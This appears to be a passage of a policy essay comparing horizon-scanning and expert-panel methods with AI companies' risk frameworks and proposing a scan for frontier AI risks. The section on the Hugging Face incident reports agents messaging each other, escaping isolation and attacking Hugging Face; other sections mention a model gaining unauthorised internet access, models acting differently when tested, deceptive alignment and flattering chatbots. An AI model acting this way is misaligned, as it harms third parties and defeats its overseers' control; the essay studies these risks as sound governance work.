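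These changes mostly affect when OpenAI looks for danger, not which harms qualify for the list. But constant monitoring can also detect behaviour that isn't on the list, which brings it closer to exploratory scanning. In September, a research model gained limited internet access during a training task. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. Any employee can now propose an incident for publication, and OpenAI also searches for incidents.

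OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, went further by establishing a process for identifying unknown risks, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the 2025 version applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. The second tier partly addresses this objection, but it also covers only named dangers.

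### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists capability thresholds that require stronger protection. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it covers additional legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI makes the same division.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. It listed cyber operations for further investigation but set no threshold for them. Anthropic left out persuasion because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood, a reason similar to OpenAI's measurability condition.

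The list has since changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a separate threat model for misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with important access might act against its developers' intentions. By then, Anthropic had also revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and the weapons threshold no longer mentions radiological or nuclear weapons.

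One of the eight main claims in the report's argument about misalignment is that "threat modeling is sufficient". This claim is useful because it lets critics dispute whether the list is complete. For example, an outside reviewer can propose a path to harm that Anthropic left out and ask why. Anthropic also makes frequent revisions, going from version 3.0 in February to version 3.4 in July, which was still current in early December (Anthropic, 2026).

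Google DeepMind identifies possible paths to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to them. It calls these "critical capability levels". Its first framework, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In February 2025 it dropped autonomy as a separate field and added an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation, citing its own research into how AI systems manipulate people.

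OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks five months before Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. Both companies had much the same evidence, so they probably disagreed because they used different criteria. Google DeepMind considered whether a model could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI required harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, and small changes in millions of people's opinions rarely lead to such a clear outcome.

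### The European route

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks for their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents and harm to public mental health. A company lists possible risks using research, incidents and what it knows about similar models, then decides which are "systemic". A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU and be able to spread widely. Speed and irreversibility also count in favour of including a risk, whereas OpenAI requires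 at least one of them.

This second duty is the closest AI regulation comes to requiring a horizon scan. Its weakness is that the company runs the scan itself and must do more work for each risk it adds.

The AI Act provides a partial check through a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give reasons, and the Commission can respond by demanding information or evaluating the model itself. But the alert must also identify a specific model, so it is poorly suited to reporting a worrying pattern across many companies' products when there is no proof against any one of them, even though such a pattern is a good signal of risk.

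### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute, a government body that tests models from several companies, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it in February 2025 and said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's research agenda also includes autonomous systems and AI's influence on people.

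Ministers decide what counts as security, so the initial selection of risks is political. That is legitimate for a public body. However, the institute has explained its choice of fields more fully than its choice of tests within them. It has not set out conditions as definite as OpenAI's five, so outsiders cannot easily tell why it created a new test for one danger and not for another.

### Likelihood, impact and novelty

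Conservation panels judge whether an issue is new to people in the field, whereas a risk meets OpenAI's "net new" condition if the harm would not be possible without frontier AI. AI help with biological weapons easily meets this condition, although it would score badly in a conservation scan because people in the field already know about it. Comparing models with the tools of 2021 also helps evaluators notice a gradual rise in danger. If they compared each model only with the previous one, ten small increases could all look negligible.

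OpenAI treats likelihood and impact as thresholds, so a path to harm can qualify whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in three. This avoids relying on uncertain probability estimates like those experts gave in the Delphi study, but the thresholds cannot be used to rank the risks OpenAI tracks. OpenAI needs separate rules for that, such as testing biological risks before chemical ones because they could be more severe.

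The frameworks are more likely than a scan's shortlist to change what somebody does, because a company such as OpenAI attaches an action to each threshold before it runs the tests.

The condition about speed also makes sense for a company. If a harm builds up slowly and people can repair it, the company can watch for it after release and correct the model. This works only if someone is watching and the correction comes before the model reaches hundreds of millions of people.

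### The requirement that a danger be measurable

A company cannot act on a risk threshold if it cannot tell when a model has crossed it. Without the condition that risks be measurable, OpenAI could list many risks and assess most of them by guesswork. Naming a test also lets outsiders check whether the company ran it.

Whether a risk can be measured depends partly on whether anyone has tried to measure it. A risk without a test stays off the regular list, which gives evaluators less reason to build one. WHO encountered the same problem, known as the streetlight effect, with little-studied diseases. The Research Categories are meant to break this cycle by funding work on risks that are not ready for tracking, and they are probably the best feature of the 2025 revision. However, a risk can stay in these categories indefinitely, so a deadline for each category would strengthen them.

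OpenAI can't fully study nuclear weapons for legal reasons, although somebody with the right clearance could. A requirement that the company itself be able to measure a risk may therefore exclude a danger that a government laboratory could test.

Persuasion is harder to classify. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how far 19 models changed the political views of nearly 77,000 people. But OpenAI's condition requires a test that closely tracks the severe harm, and researchers cannot yet show how a shift of a few points after one conversation relates to a stolen election.

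Risks can also become harder to measure, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore separates fixed tests for known risks from monitoring and from adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to bring out bad behaviour. Monitoring and auditing are more expensive and harder to compare between models, but they don't require anyone to specify the exact failure in advance.

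### Chatbots that reinforce delusions

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that asked whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. By 2025 there were many reports of chatbots agreeing with users' delusions and encouraging them.

The company frameworks did not list effects on users' emotional well-being. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it continued to study these effects, but outside the tracked categories. That same month, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. OpenAI later acknowledged that its release process had no test for such flattery, and that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had released the update because the other tests and users' ratings looked good.

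Researchers had published tests for flattery by 2023, so measurability was not the main obstacle. The danger would have been harder to fit to two other conditions. It develops over weeks of conversation and affects scattered individuals, so it is hard to describe as one severe and sudden harm. It also fits poorly in the EU Code's manipulation category, which concerns strategic distortion of behaviour, because a chatbot can flatter without a strategy. The Code's example of public mental health is a closer fit, but companies can decide that it does not apply.

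In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Some of them would have been ill anyway, and the figure does not show how many a chatbot had made worse. OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard release tests. A specific warning about the risk had existed for about two years before there was a regular test for it.

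### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages, got past the controls around them and attacked Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

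OpenAI had foreseen much of this. In the cybersecurity section of its 2025 framework, it described this kind of escape specifically, warning that a model able to work alone for long periods might get past the barriers and monitoring that constrain it, and that this could compromise the company's ability to handle every other risk. OpenAI covered communication between agents less well, mentioning models colluding with the systems that oversee them but not large groups of agents working together. The EU Code lists collusion between AI systems as a possible source of risk, and "multi-agent risks" is one of the 24 kinds of risk in the Delphi study.

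The incident happened while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. The test was designed to measure what the agents could do to their assigned targets, but the danger was that their isolation might fail. OpenAI later introduced requirements that include continuous testing of the isolation barriers.

OpenAI was not running monitoring on the model that escaped in the Hugging Face breach. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was also a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so it received less attention under a framework centred on releases. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) refers to incidents at other frontier laboratories in which models escaped their controls during testing.

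An auditor should conclude that OpenAI's list correctly included hacking but that its testing failed. Britain failed in a similar way when it prepared for the wrong pandemic. Asking where each listed risk could first cause harm would have helped OpenAI more than adding risks to the list. For hacking, that place was the company's own test environment.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

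OpenAI already listed cybersecurity as a tracked risk, and Anthropic had been investigating cyber operations since at least 2025. But OpenAI's thresholds mostly describe software flaws and attacks on particular systems. A programmer can usually fix a software flaw in one product, but a weakness in the mathematics behind an encryption method may require replacing every product that uses it, which can take years. OpenAI's 2025 framework does not mention such weaknesses, although a broad reading of "novel strategies for cyberattacks" could include them.

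Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extends the company's protections to cover new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography, which suggests that the earlier rules did not clearly cover this danger. Both companies found the weaknesses before releasing the models involved. Because the methods are withheld, however, outsiders cannot tell whether either company had a regular test for this ability or came across it during broader research. An auditor could credit the companies with early detection, but would need confidential records to establish that their lists of risks to test led to it.

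Some of the preparation was originally for quantum computers, which cryptographers had worried for decades would break common encryption methods. In 2024 the United States published its first encryption standards designed to resist quantum attacks. The companies report that the new weaknesses do not affect those standards, and both now plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027.

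## What the scans have in common and where they differ

Most of the scans follow similar steps, but they differ in their criteria and in whether anyone has to act on the result. The table compares five scans with the Delphi study of AI risks and OpenAI's framework, both of which rank or select AI risks without searching broadly for signals.

| Exercise and what it covers | Who decides | Criteria | How scores are combined | How often | Who must act | What is known of its accuracy |
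|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual conservation scan: little-known issues for wildlife | 26 scientists, practitioners and policy-makers (2026) | Novelty and impact, in one score | Median rank | Yearly | Nobody | 11 of the first 15 issues grew at least moderately, by a mostly internal review |
| British invasive species scan: species not yet established | 28 specialists (2013) | Arrival, establishment, harm | Product, then open debate | 2013, 2019, 2025 | No fixed user | 31 of 92 listed species arrived in about ten years |
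| WHO list: diseases that need research | 24 experts (2017), over 200 scientists (2024) | Seven or eight weighted criteria, later a single risk rating | Weighted sum, then debate | 2015, 2017, 2018, 2024 | WHO, with funders free to ignore it | Named two of four later emergencies |
| English medicines scan: drugs nearing a licence | Innovation Observatory staff | New drug or use, within NICE's remit, expected date | Pass or fail | Continuous | NICE | An earlier British centre flagged about 71% of the technologies that later mattered |
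| Bioengineering scan: new issues in the field | 38 participants (2020) | Plausibility, novelty and impact, in one score | Average z-score | 2017, 2020 | Nobody | No full audit |
| AI risk study: 24 kinds of risk | 272 experts | Likelihood of five levels of harm | Average severity | Once, in 2025 | Nobody | Its forecasts run to 2030 |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework: dangerous capabilities | The company | Five conditions | All must be met | Irregular revisions | OpenAI | No full audit |

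The last column can't show which method is best, because it counts very different outcomes as success, such as a species in a national database and an issue that "grew moderately". The most reliable figures come from scans of named species and products that were already on their way. Hulme describes much of the work on invasive species as environmental scanning, a search for near-term information. Much less is known about how well panels find dangers that nobody has named.

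### How the criteria decide the errors

Each set of criteria makes some errors more likely than others. The conservation panel's novelty filter excludes familiar dangers, and the British panel's minimum scores exclude improbable ones. WHO's focus on neglected diseases led it to pass over mpox, while OpenAI's measurability condition favours dangers that people can already test for.

In 2023, for example, a conservation-style panel might well have listed the little-known warning about chatbots and delusions and rejected the risk of AI helping with biological weapons. OpenAI's later conditions would have done the opposite. Neither outcome requires an expert to misjudge the evidence, so better experts would not have helped.

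Recall bias, by contrast, can distort the scores under any criteria. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes signs of it in forecasts of conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. For one question, participants estimated how many of a set of southern reefs would show coral bleaching. News of bleaching spread while they were discussing their answers, and their estimates typically rose, although many of the reports were about the warmer northern reefs.

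### Delphi groups and ordinary meetings

Experiments generally favour Delphi over ordinary meetings, but the advantage is modest and the subjects are often students answering factual questions. In the published comparisons counted by Rowe and Wright (2001) in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Delphi groups did better than meetings in five studies, worse in one and the same in one. They also did better than the simple average of estimates from people who never interacted in 12 studies, worse in two and the same in two. An earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

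Counting how often a method wins doesn't show by how much it wins. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, randomly assigned 227 students to 44 small groups, 11 for each method. Every group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 2000. Delphi groups were wrong by 5.6 percentage points on average, nominal groups by 5.9, prediction markets by 7.1 and ordinary meetings by 7.2. Nominal groups hold a discussion between two rounds of private estimates, and in prediction markets people trade shares that pay out according to the correct answer.

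Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Delphi clearly beat the meetings on two of ten questions and did clearly worse on none. The set-up probably helped the meetings, since no student outranked another and nobody had special knowledge to share. Markets may also do better in other settings, because a field experiment in *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* found them as good as Delphi for long-term forecasts.

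The students liked meetings more than Delphi but had the least confidence in the answers meetings produced. They had the most confidence in Delphi's answers, even though they noticed more disagreement. An organiser who chose a method by how much participants enjoyed it would probably choose a meeting.

Rowe and Wright stress that many experiments test a simplified Delphi in which people see only the group's average. In one of their own experiments, some people saw the average, some saw the other participants' reasons, and some got no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but the changes they made were more likely to improve accuracy. Showing only an average may encourage people to conform without giving them anything to learn from.

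Sharing the reasons behind scores does not always prevent a group from moving towards a wrong answer. Mukherjee, Hugé and colleagues, in *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation*, cite an experiment in which a wrong majority pulled the minority towards its view whatever kind of feedback people received. If a scan stops when its scores converge, its organisers could easily mistake this shift for progress.

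A more basic limit is that most scans collect judgments that can't be right or wrong. A score of 700 for novelty and impact can't be checked against a correct value, as an estimate of the share of Americans over 65 can. *Delphi Critique*, an early attack on the method, criticized vague questions that led to ambiguous results. Bolger and Wright (2016), in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, argue that people judge uncertainty well only on tasks where they can learn from their mistakes. A panel member who looks ten years ahead may get little feedback before retiring. The experiments are therefore a good reason to prefer private scores and written reasons to an open meeting, but they provide little evidence of how accurate the resulting shortlist will be.

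### The IDEA protocol step by step

The reef study shows how the IDEA protocol works in practice. Hemming and colleagues recruited 76 people, divided them randomly into eight groups and ran the whole exercise by email after an opening conference call. It had four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each person researched the questions alone. For each quantity they gave a lowest value, a highest value, a best estimate and their confidence that the truth lay within that range.
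2. **Discuss.** Everyone saw the group's estimates and comments under code names. The facilitator asked people with high or low answers to explain them, and the group cleared up any confusion about the question.
3. **Estimate.** Each person privately gave a second set of answers.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers averaged the second answers.

One question was about the density of coral-eating starfish that surveyors would find at Rib Reef. A participant answered 60, realised during the discussion that this was a mistake, and changed it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. In a group of ten, that correction alone would lower the average by about six, so discussion can be very useful even if nobody changes their view of the reef.

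Eighteen people dropped out after the first round. Of the 44 who then changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' ranges were meant to contain the truth 80 per cent of the time, and they did so 69 per cent of the time before discussion and 77 per cent after it. Discussion had a much weaker effect on the groups' best estimates, since only about 52 per cent of the changes brought a group closer to the truth.

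*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) tested IDEA on 25 published findings in social science. Five groups of five people estimated the chance that a repeat study would confirm each finding. Of the 625 individual judgements, 254 improved after discussion, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. The average forecast was on the right side of 50 per cent for 21 of the 25 findings.

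This is a strong result, but IDEA may not be the reason for it. In an earlier exercise with different findings, a simple survey was right on 18 of 21. Neither test of IDEA included a group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. Experts can also make the same mistake as each other. When experts forecast the results of five repeat studies in cancer biology, 73 per cent of their forecasts predicted success, but none of the five studies succeeded.

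*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* followed IDEA's sequence but asked for one suitability score per issue instead of a range. The organisers decided against uncertainty estimates because experts judge their own uncertainty badly and might become overconfident. The reef results suggest this worry was overstated, because the groups' ranges were nearly as reliable as intended. But the reef questions were about measurable quantities a few months ahead, and nobody has shown that ranges would be as reliable for a novel issue ten years away.

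### Measuring agreement with Kendall's W

An average score can hide a divided panel, but Kendall's W shows how far the members' rankings agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose three people rank four AI risks, with 1 as the most urgent:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Weapons | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Deception | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Persuasion | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

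If the rankings had nothing in common, the totals would all be close to the average of 7.5. The differences from that average are −3.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 4.5, and their squares add up to 35. With identical rankings the squares would add up to 45, so W is 35/45, or 0.78. For *m* people and *n* risks, the largest possible sum of squares is *m*²(*n*³ − *n*)/12.

If Chloe instead ranks the risks 4, 3, 2, 1, the totals become 7, 6, 8 and 9, and W falls to 0.11. Ana and Ben still agree almost completely, so a low W can result from either general disagreement or one firm dissenter. The organisers have to look at the individual rankings to find out which.

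Panel size also affects W. Three people ranking at random would get a W of about 0.33 on average, and 21 people about 0.05. The 0.150 that Wintle and colleagues reported for the 2017 bioengineering scan was therefore about three times the average expected by chance.

### Who sits on the panel

Adding experts reduces random error, but it helps much less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose all the experts make errors of similar size, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3. The average of 20 experts then has an expected squared error of 33.5 per cent of a single expert's. Doubling the panel to 40 reduces this only to 31.8 per cent. Keeping 20 experts but choosing people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 reduces it to 14.5 per cent.

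This is the best argument for a mixed panel. Rowe and Wright recommend 5 to 20 people with different kinds of knowledge. In the reef study, groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 remaining participants combined. In *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, Wright and Rowe add that people are more likely to change their minds for good reasons when the group is mixed and minority opinions have some protection.

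Identifying the most accurate individuals in advance is harder. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own expertise predicted accuracy. Women's first-round ranges contained the correct answer 81 per cent of the time and men's 61 per cent, partly because women gave wider ranges. Yet when participants recommended experts, they were twice as likely to name a man as a woman. These results raise doubts about exercises such as the AI risk study, in which people chose which risks they knew enough to rate.

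There is less evidence about how a panel's diversity affects a scan. Half of the 38 participants in the 2020 bioengineering scan were new, the panel was more international than in 2017, and its list differed greatly from the 2017 one. But the organisers had also widened the definition of the field, and three years of research had passed, which could also explain the difference. A cleaner test would be to give the same longlist to two differently composed panels at the same time.

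Organisers can also gather ideas from more people without enlarging the panel. At least 369 people contributed ideas to *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, but only the 20 core participants scored them. Asking more people reduces the chance that an issue goes unproposed, but an unfamiliar issue still advances only if the same few people score it highly.

### Which biases have been measured

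Some biases have been measured in the scans themselves, but others are inferred from experiments or from what organisers have noticed.

| Bias | Evidence | Remedy and how far it has been tested |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Measured: 22 of the 46 species that the British panel rated "very likely" to arrive did so | Asking for a range and a confidence level reduces it in estimation studies |
| Optimism about dates | Measured: 67% of drug companies' forecasts made over two years ahead were too early | Newer forecasts were less optimistic but only slightly more accurate |
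| Specialists favouring their own fields | Sutherland and colleagues looked for it in ten years of conservation scans and found little | Wide canvassing may help, but its effect is untested |
| Preference for familiar issues | Organisers have noticed it, and some record how many participants know each issue | Secret devil's advocates, tried once, added little novelty |
| Broad issues outscoring narrow ones | Reported by the bioengineering organisers, without figures | Guidance on breadth, untested |
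| Recall bias | Suspected at WHO, with signs in the reef study | Scoring descriptions with the names removed, untested |
| Deference to high-status or forceful members | Inferred from psychology | Anonymous scoring, tested in experiments as part of Delphi |

The best-tested remedies address how a group discusses and scores issues, so they can't help when an issue never reaches the longlist, as happened with mpox in 2018.

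### Committed users and published lists

A scan is much more likely to lead to action when someone has committed to using its results than when it is only published. NICE took up nearly all the topics that the Innovation Observatory sent it, because it needed a supply of medicines to assess. Australia's government has a similar arrangement for threats to its farms and wildlife. Its scanning system picked up a report of a herpes virus on a British oyster farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. The government then required all used aquaculture equipment to be decontaminated on arrival. The annual conservation scan, by contrast, is published for readers who have no duty to respond to it.

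A scan is also easier to check when it has a committed user. NICE recorded what it did with each topic, so researchers could trace the results, whereas someone studying a published list has no such record.

But the user's needs also limit the search. A problem outside NICE's remit would not qualify however serious it was, and a company that scans its own AI models has a reason to keep the list short. A published scan can include problems that are nobody's responsibility yet. Most of the conservation organisations surveyed had not heard of microplastics when the panel listed them in 2009, so they could hardly have asked anyone to look for them.

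## What a scan for frontier AI risks would need

A scan for frontier AI risks should produce a ranked list of tests that a named organisation has to respond to. Other fields have tried most of the parts of such a scan, but AI researchers seldom use them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists horizon scanning among methods that are not yet common in AI risk assessment. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early safeguards may prove unnecessary but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. Testing eases this dilemma because a test usually costs less than a safeguard, and nobody has to commit to the safeguard before seeing the result.

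Two existing proposals cover part of the work. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposes that developers report dangerous capabilities to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which would sort the reports and pass them on. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* recommends that developers share information with the British government, whose experts would turn it into recommendations. Both proposals start from what developers already know. A scan would also need a way to find dangers that no developer has tested for and choose between them.

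### A user who has to answer

A list is more likely to lead to action when someone has committed to using it, as NICE has in England. An AI scan should therefore have a named user before it starts, who must answer every item within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days. The user could agree to run the test, pass the item to a better-placed body, or decline and give a reason. Since the user would only have to answer, the panel could list an awkward item without forcing anyone to spend weeks on it. The answers would also give auditors a record to check.

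Companies need a similar rule for their own staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company's framework did not mention any way for a risk discovered in open-ended testing to trigger further analysis of how it could cause harm.

### Items narrow enough to test

Evaluators can't build a test for an item as broad as "cyberattacks". If a panel member submits "AI agents might collude", the organisers could ask for a narrower, testable version, such as "Within 12 months, agents that share files will pass each other instructions for getting round a restriction, and the operator's monitoring will not flag it." The submitter should also state where the harm could first occur, which for the Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's own test environment.

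Some items need a response other than a test. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* recommends quick containment for harms that are already frequent, long-term monitoring for harms that build up slowly, and testing before release for harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse. The panel should send dangers that a model test can't reveal, such as the concentration of power, to a different user of the scan. It also shouldn't reject an item because no test exists yet, since that would bring back the streetlight effect.

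### Where the signals would come from

A scan can start with incident databases, but they are skewed. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many of them depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. Near misses, in which something goes wrong but does no harm, are even harder to find. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

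Research papers can reveal a danger before it causes an incident, though the earliest signs are often in grey literature, such as reports, preprints and technical notes that no journal has published. Incident reports and papers describe things somebody has already noticed. To look for events without a precedent, panel members could start from a harm and work backwards through its possible causes. Engineers call this fishbone analysis, after the shape of the diagram. Ziosi and colleagues report that it suits uncertain situations but works poorly for causes that reinforce one another, such as competition between companies.

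The earliest evidence is often in AI companies' unreleased test results. Drug companies have a commercial reason to share such information that AI companies lack, so the scan would need a law requiring AI companies to report it, as IAPS proposes, or a contract with them. A few people with permission to read the results could summarise them for the panel.

The organisers should also let people propose as many items as they like, since WHO's limit of two nominations may have helped keep mpox off its list.

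### A mixed panel with declared interests

About 20 people with different kinds of knowledge would be enough to score the items. They might include people who build evaluations, security specialists, social scientists, company staff and people who deal with users' complaints. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an exercise in which 19 experts from several fields discussed emerging issues and then stress-tested their findings. Its organisers accept that these precautions could not fully prevent people from deferring to high-status members or converging on the concerns of the moment. Private scoring is a useful extra protection against these biases.

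Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their panellists may have worked for organisations with a commercial or political interest in AI. They kept the answers anonymous, reported them only in aggregate and excluded anyone with a competing interest from the design and analysis. An AI scan could also publish the median score for each type of employer, if each group was large enough to keep its members anonymous.

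Conflicts of interest can push scores in either direction. A company's employee may want a risk to rank low, while an evaluator may want it to rank high to get a grant to build the test. Both should be free to present evidence, but neither should score that risk.

The panel should give separate scores for how likely the risk is, how much harm it would do, how much of that harm a test would help to avert, and what the test would cost. Few people can judge all four. A virologist may know how hard it is to grow a pathogen but not how long an AI evaluation takes to build, so the organisers should direct each question to people who can answer it. They should ask for a range as well as a best estimate, as in the IDEA protocol. They can record novelty, but it shouldn't affect the ranking, and they shouldn't set a minimum probability like the one that removed unlikely invaders from the British list.

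### What to publish

The organisers should publish the method, the criteria and the user's answers. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a risk register record the scope, the assumptions, how people identified each risk, and every later change. An auditor needs this history to tell a good forecast from an entry that somebody rewrote later without disclosing it.

A restricted annex should hold any details that would help an attacker, along with the scores for the items those details describe. The public version should still give the number of withheld items and the general field of each, unless the field alone would reveal too much. The annex should also include the sensitive items that the panel rejected, so that an auditor can check them.

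### Ranking tests by what they would change

According to Saeri and colleagues, the risk management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood times impact, then divide their effort in proportion to the expected harm. This is a reasonable way to decide which risks matter. To decide which test to run, evaluators also need to know what the result would change. A simple rule based on the value of information is:

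**Value per unit of cost = probability of the risk × harm × share of that harm the result would lead people to avert ÷ cost of the evaluation**

Consider three invented risks, with harm and cost in arbitrary units:

| Risk | Probability | Harm | Share averted | Cost | Probability × harm | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100 | 5% | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 5% | 100 | 40% | 1 | 5 | 2 |
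| C | 2% | 300 | 50% | 4 | 6 | 0.75 |

Risk A might be a well-known danger that companies already guard against, so another test would change little. Companies have no safeguard against B but would add one if a test found it. C would do the most harm, but testing for it requires an expensive trial with human volunteers. The test for C would avert 0.02 × 300 × 0.50 = 3 units of harm on average at a cost of 4, which is 0.75 units of harm per unit of cost. Ranking the risks by likelihood times harm gives the order A, C, B, while the rule gives B, A, C.

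The share averted is the hardest number to estimate, so it helps to break it down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes three ways an evaluation can fail to help: testers don't detect a capability, people misunderstand its significance, or other priorities override an accurate result. For B, the panel might estimate that the test would detect the danger 80 per cent of the time, that the company would then act 75 per cent of the time, and that its response would prevent two-thirds of the harm. Multiplying these gives a share averted of 40 per cent.

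*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly designs cybersecurity tests around the decisions they are meant to inform. If nobody can name a decision that a result might change, the share averted is zero, so the test has no value under this rule.

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues is the closest existing attempt at such a ranking. But their "promise" scores come from levels of agreement, so a research area that scores 20 is not necessarily twice as valuable as one that scores 10. Asking for probabilities and amounts of harm is harder, but the results can be compared, and some can be checked later.

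### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores false alarms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) points out that a model that answers biology questions correctly can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon, so a worrying test result may lead a company to delay a harmless product. Suppose the test for B gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases where there is no danger, and each false alarm does 10 units of damage. Since the danger is absent 95 per cent of the time, the average loss is 0.95 × 0.10 × 10 = 0.95. This reduces B's value from 2 to 1.05, barely more than A's if the test for A has no false alarms.

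A false all-clear can be worse, because a company might remove a safeguard in response, and the test would then have increased the harm. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which can make results misleadingly good. The rule also leaves out the benefit of a correct all-clear, which could let a company drop an expensive precaution.

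Another problem is that risks and tests overlap. A test of whether agents can escape from isolation is relevant to both hacking and loss of control, so scoring it under only one heading would undervalue it. Conversely, if one new safeguard would protect against two risks, a test for one risk that led a company to adopt the safeguard would make a test for the other less valuable.

Even with perfect estimates, running the tests in ranked order can waste capacity. Suppose evaluators have five units of capacity. If they follow the ranking, they test for B and A, which averts 3 units of harm on average, and the remaining three units of capacity aren't enough to test for C. Testing for B and C instead would use all five units and avert 5 units of harm on average. The organisers should therefore compare combinations of tests that fit the available capacity, as well as ranking the tests individually.

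### Changing the inputs

The most serious weakness is that people have to guess most of the inputs. Errors in a multiplication compound, so if the estimates of probability, harm and share averted are all twice as high as they should be, the result is eight times too high. The organisers can see how fragile the order is by changing one number at a time:

| Change | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | New order |
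|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | B, A, C |
| Share averted for A is 12%, not 5% | 2.4 | 2 | 0.75 | A, B, C |
| Share averted for B is 16%, not 40% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | A, B, C |
| Probability of C is 6%, not 2% | 1 | 2 | 2.25 | C, B, A |
| Cost of C is 2, not 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | B, C, A |

These changes are modest for quantities that nobody has measured. The organisers should also vary several inputs at once. Suppose each input's true value has a 90 per cent chance of lying between half and double the panel's estimate. If the errors are independent and log-normal, and the costs are known, B would be more valuable than A about 75 per cent of the time. That is enough reason to test for B first, but not to drop A.

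WHO's sensitivity tests always reused the same experts' answers. To avoid this weakness, an AI panel should also recalculate its ranking without each group of members in turn, such as company staff. It could then publish the AI tests in priority bands, as the British panel did for invasive species, instead of giving each test an exact rank.

### A calendar with triggers

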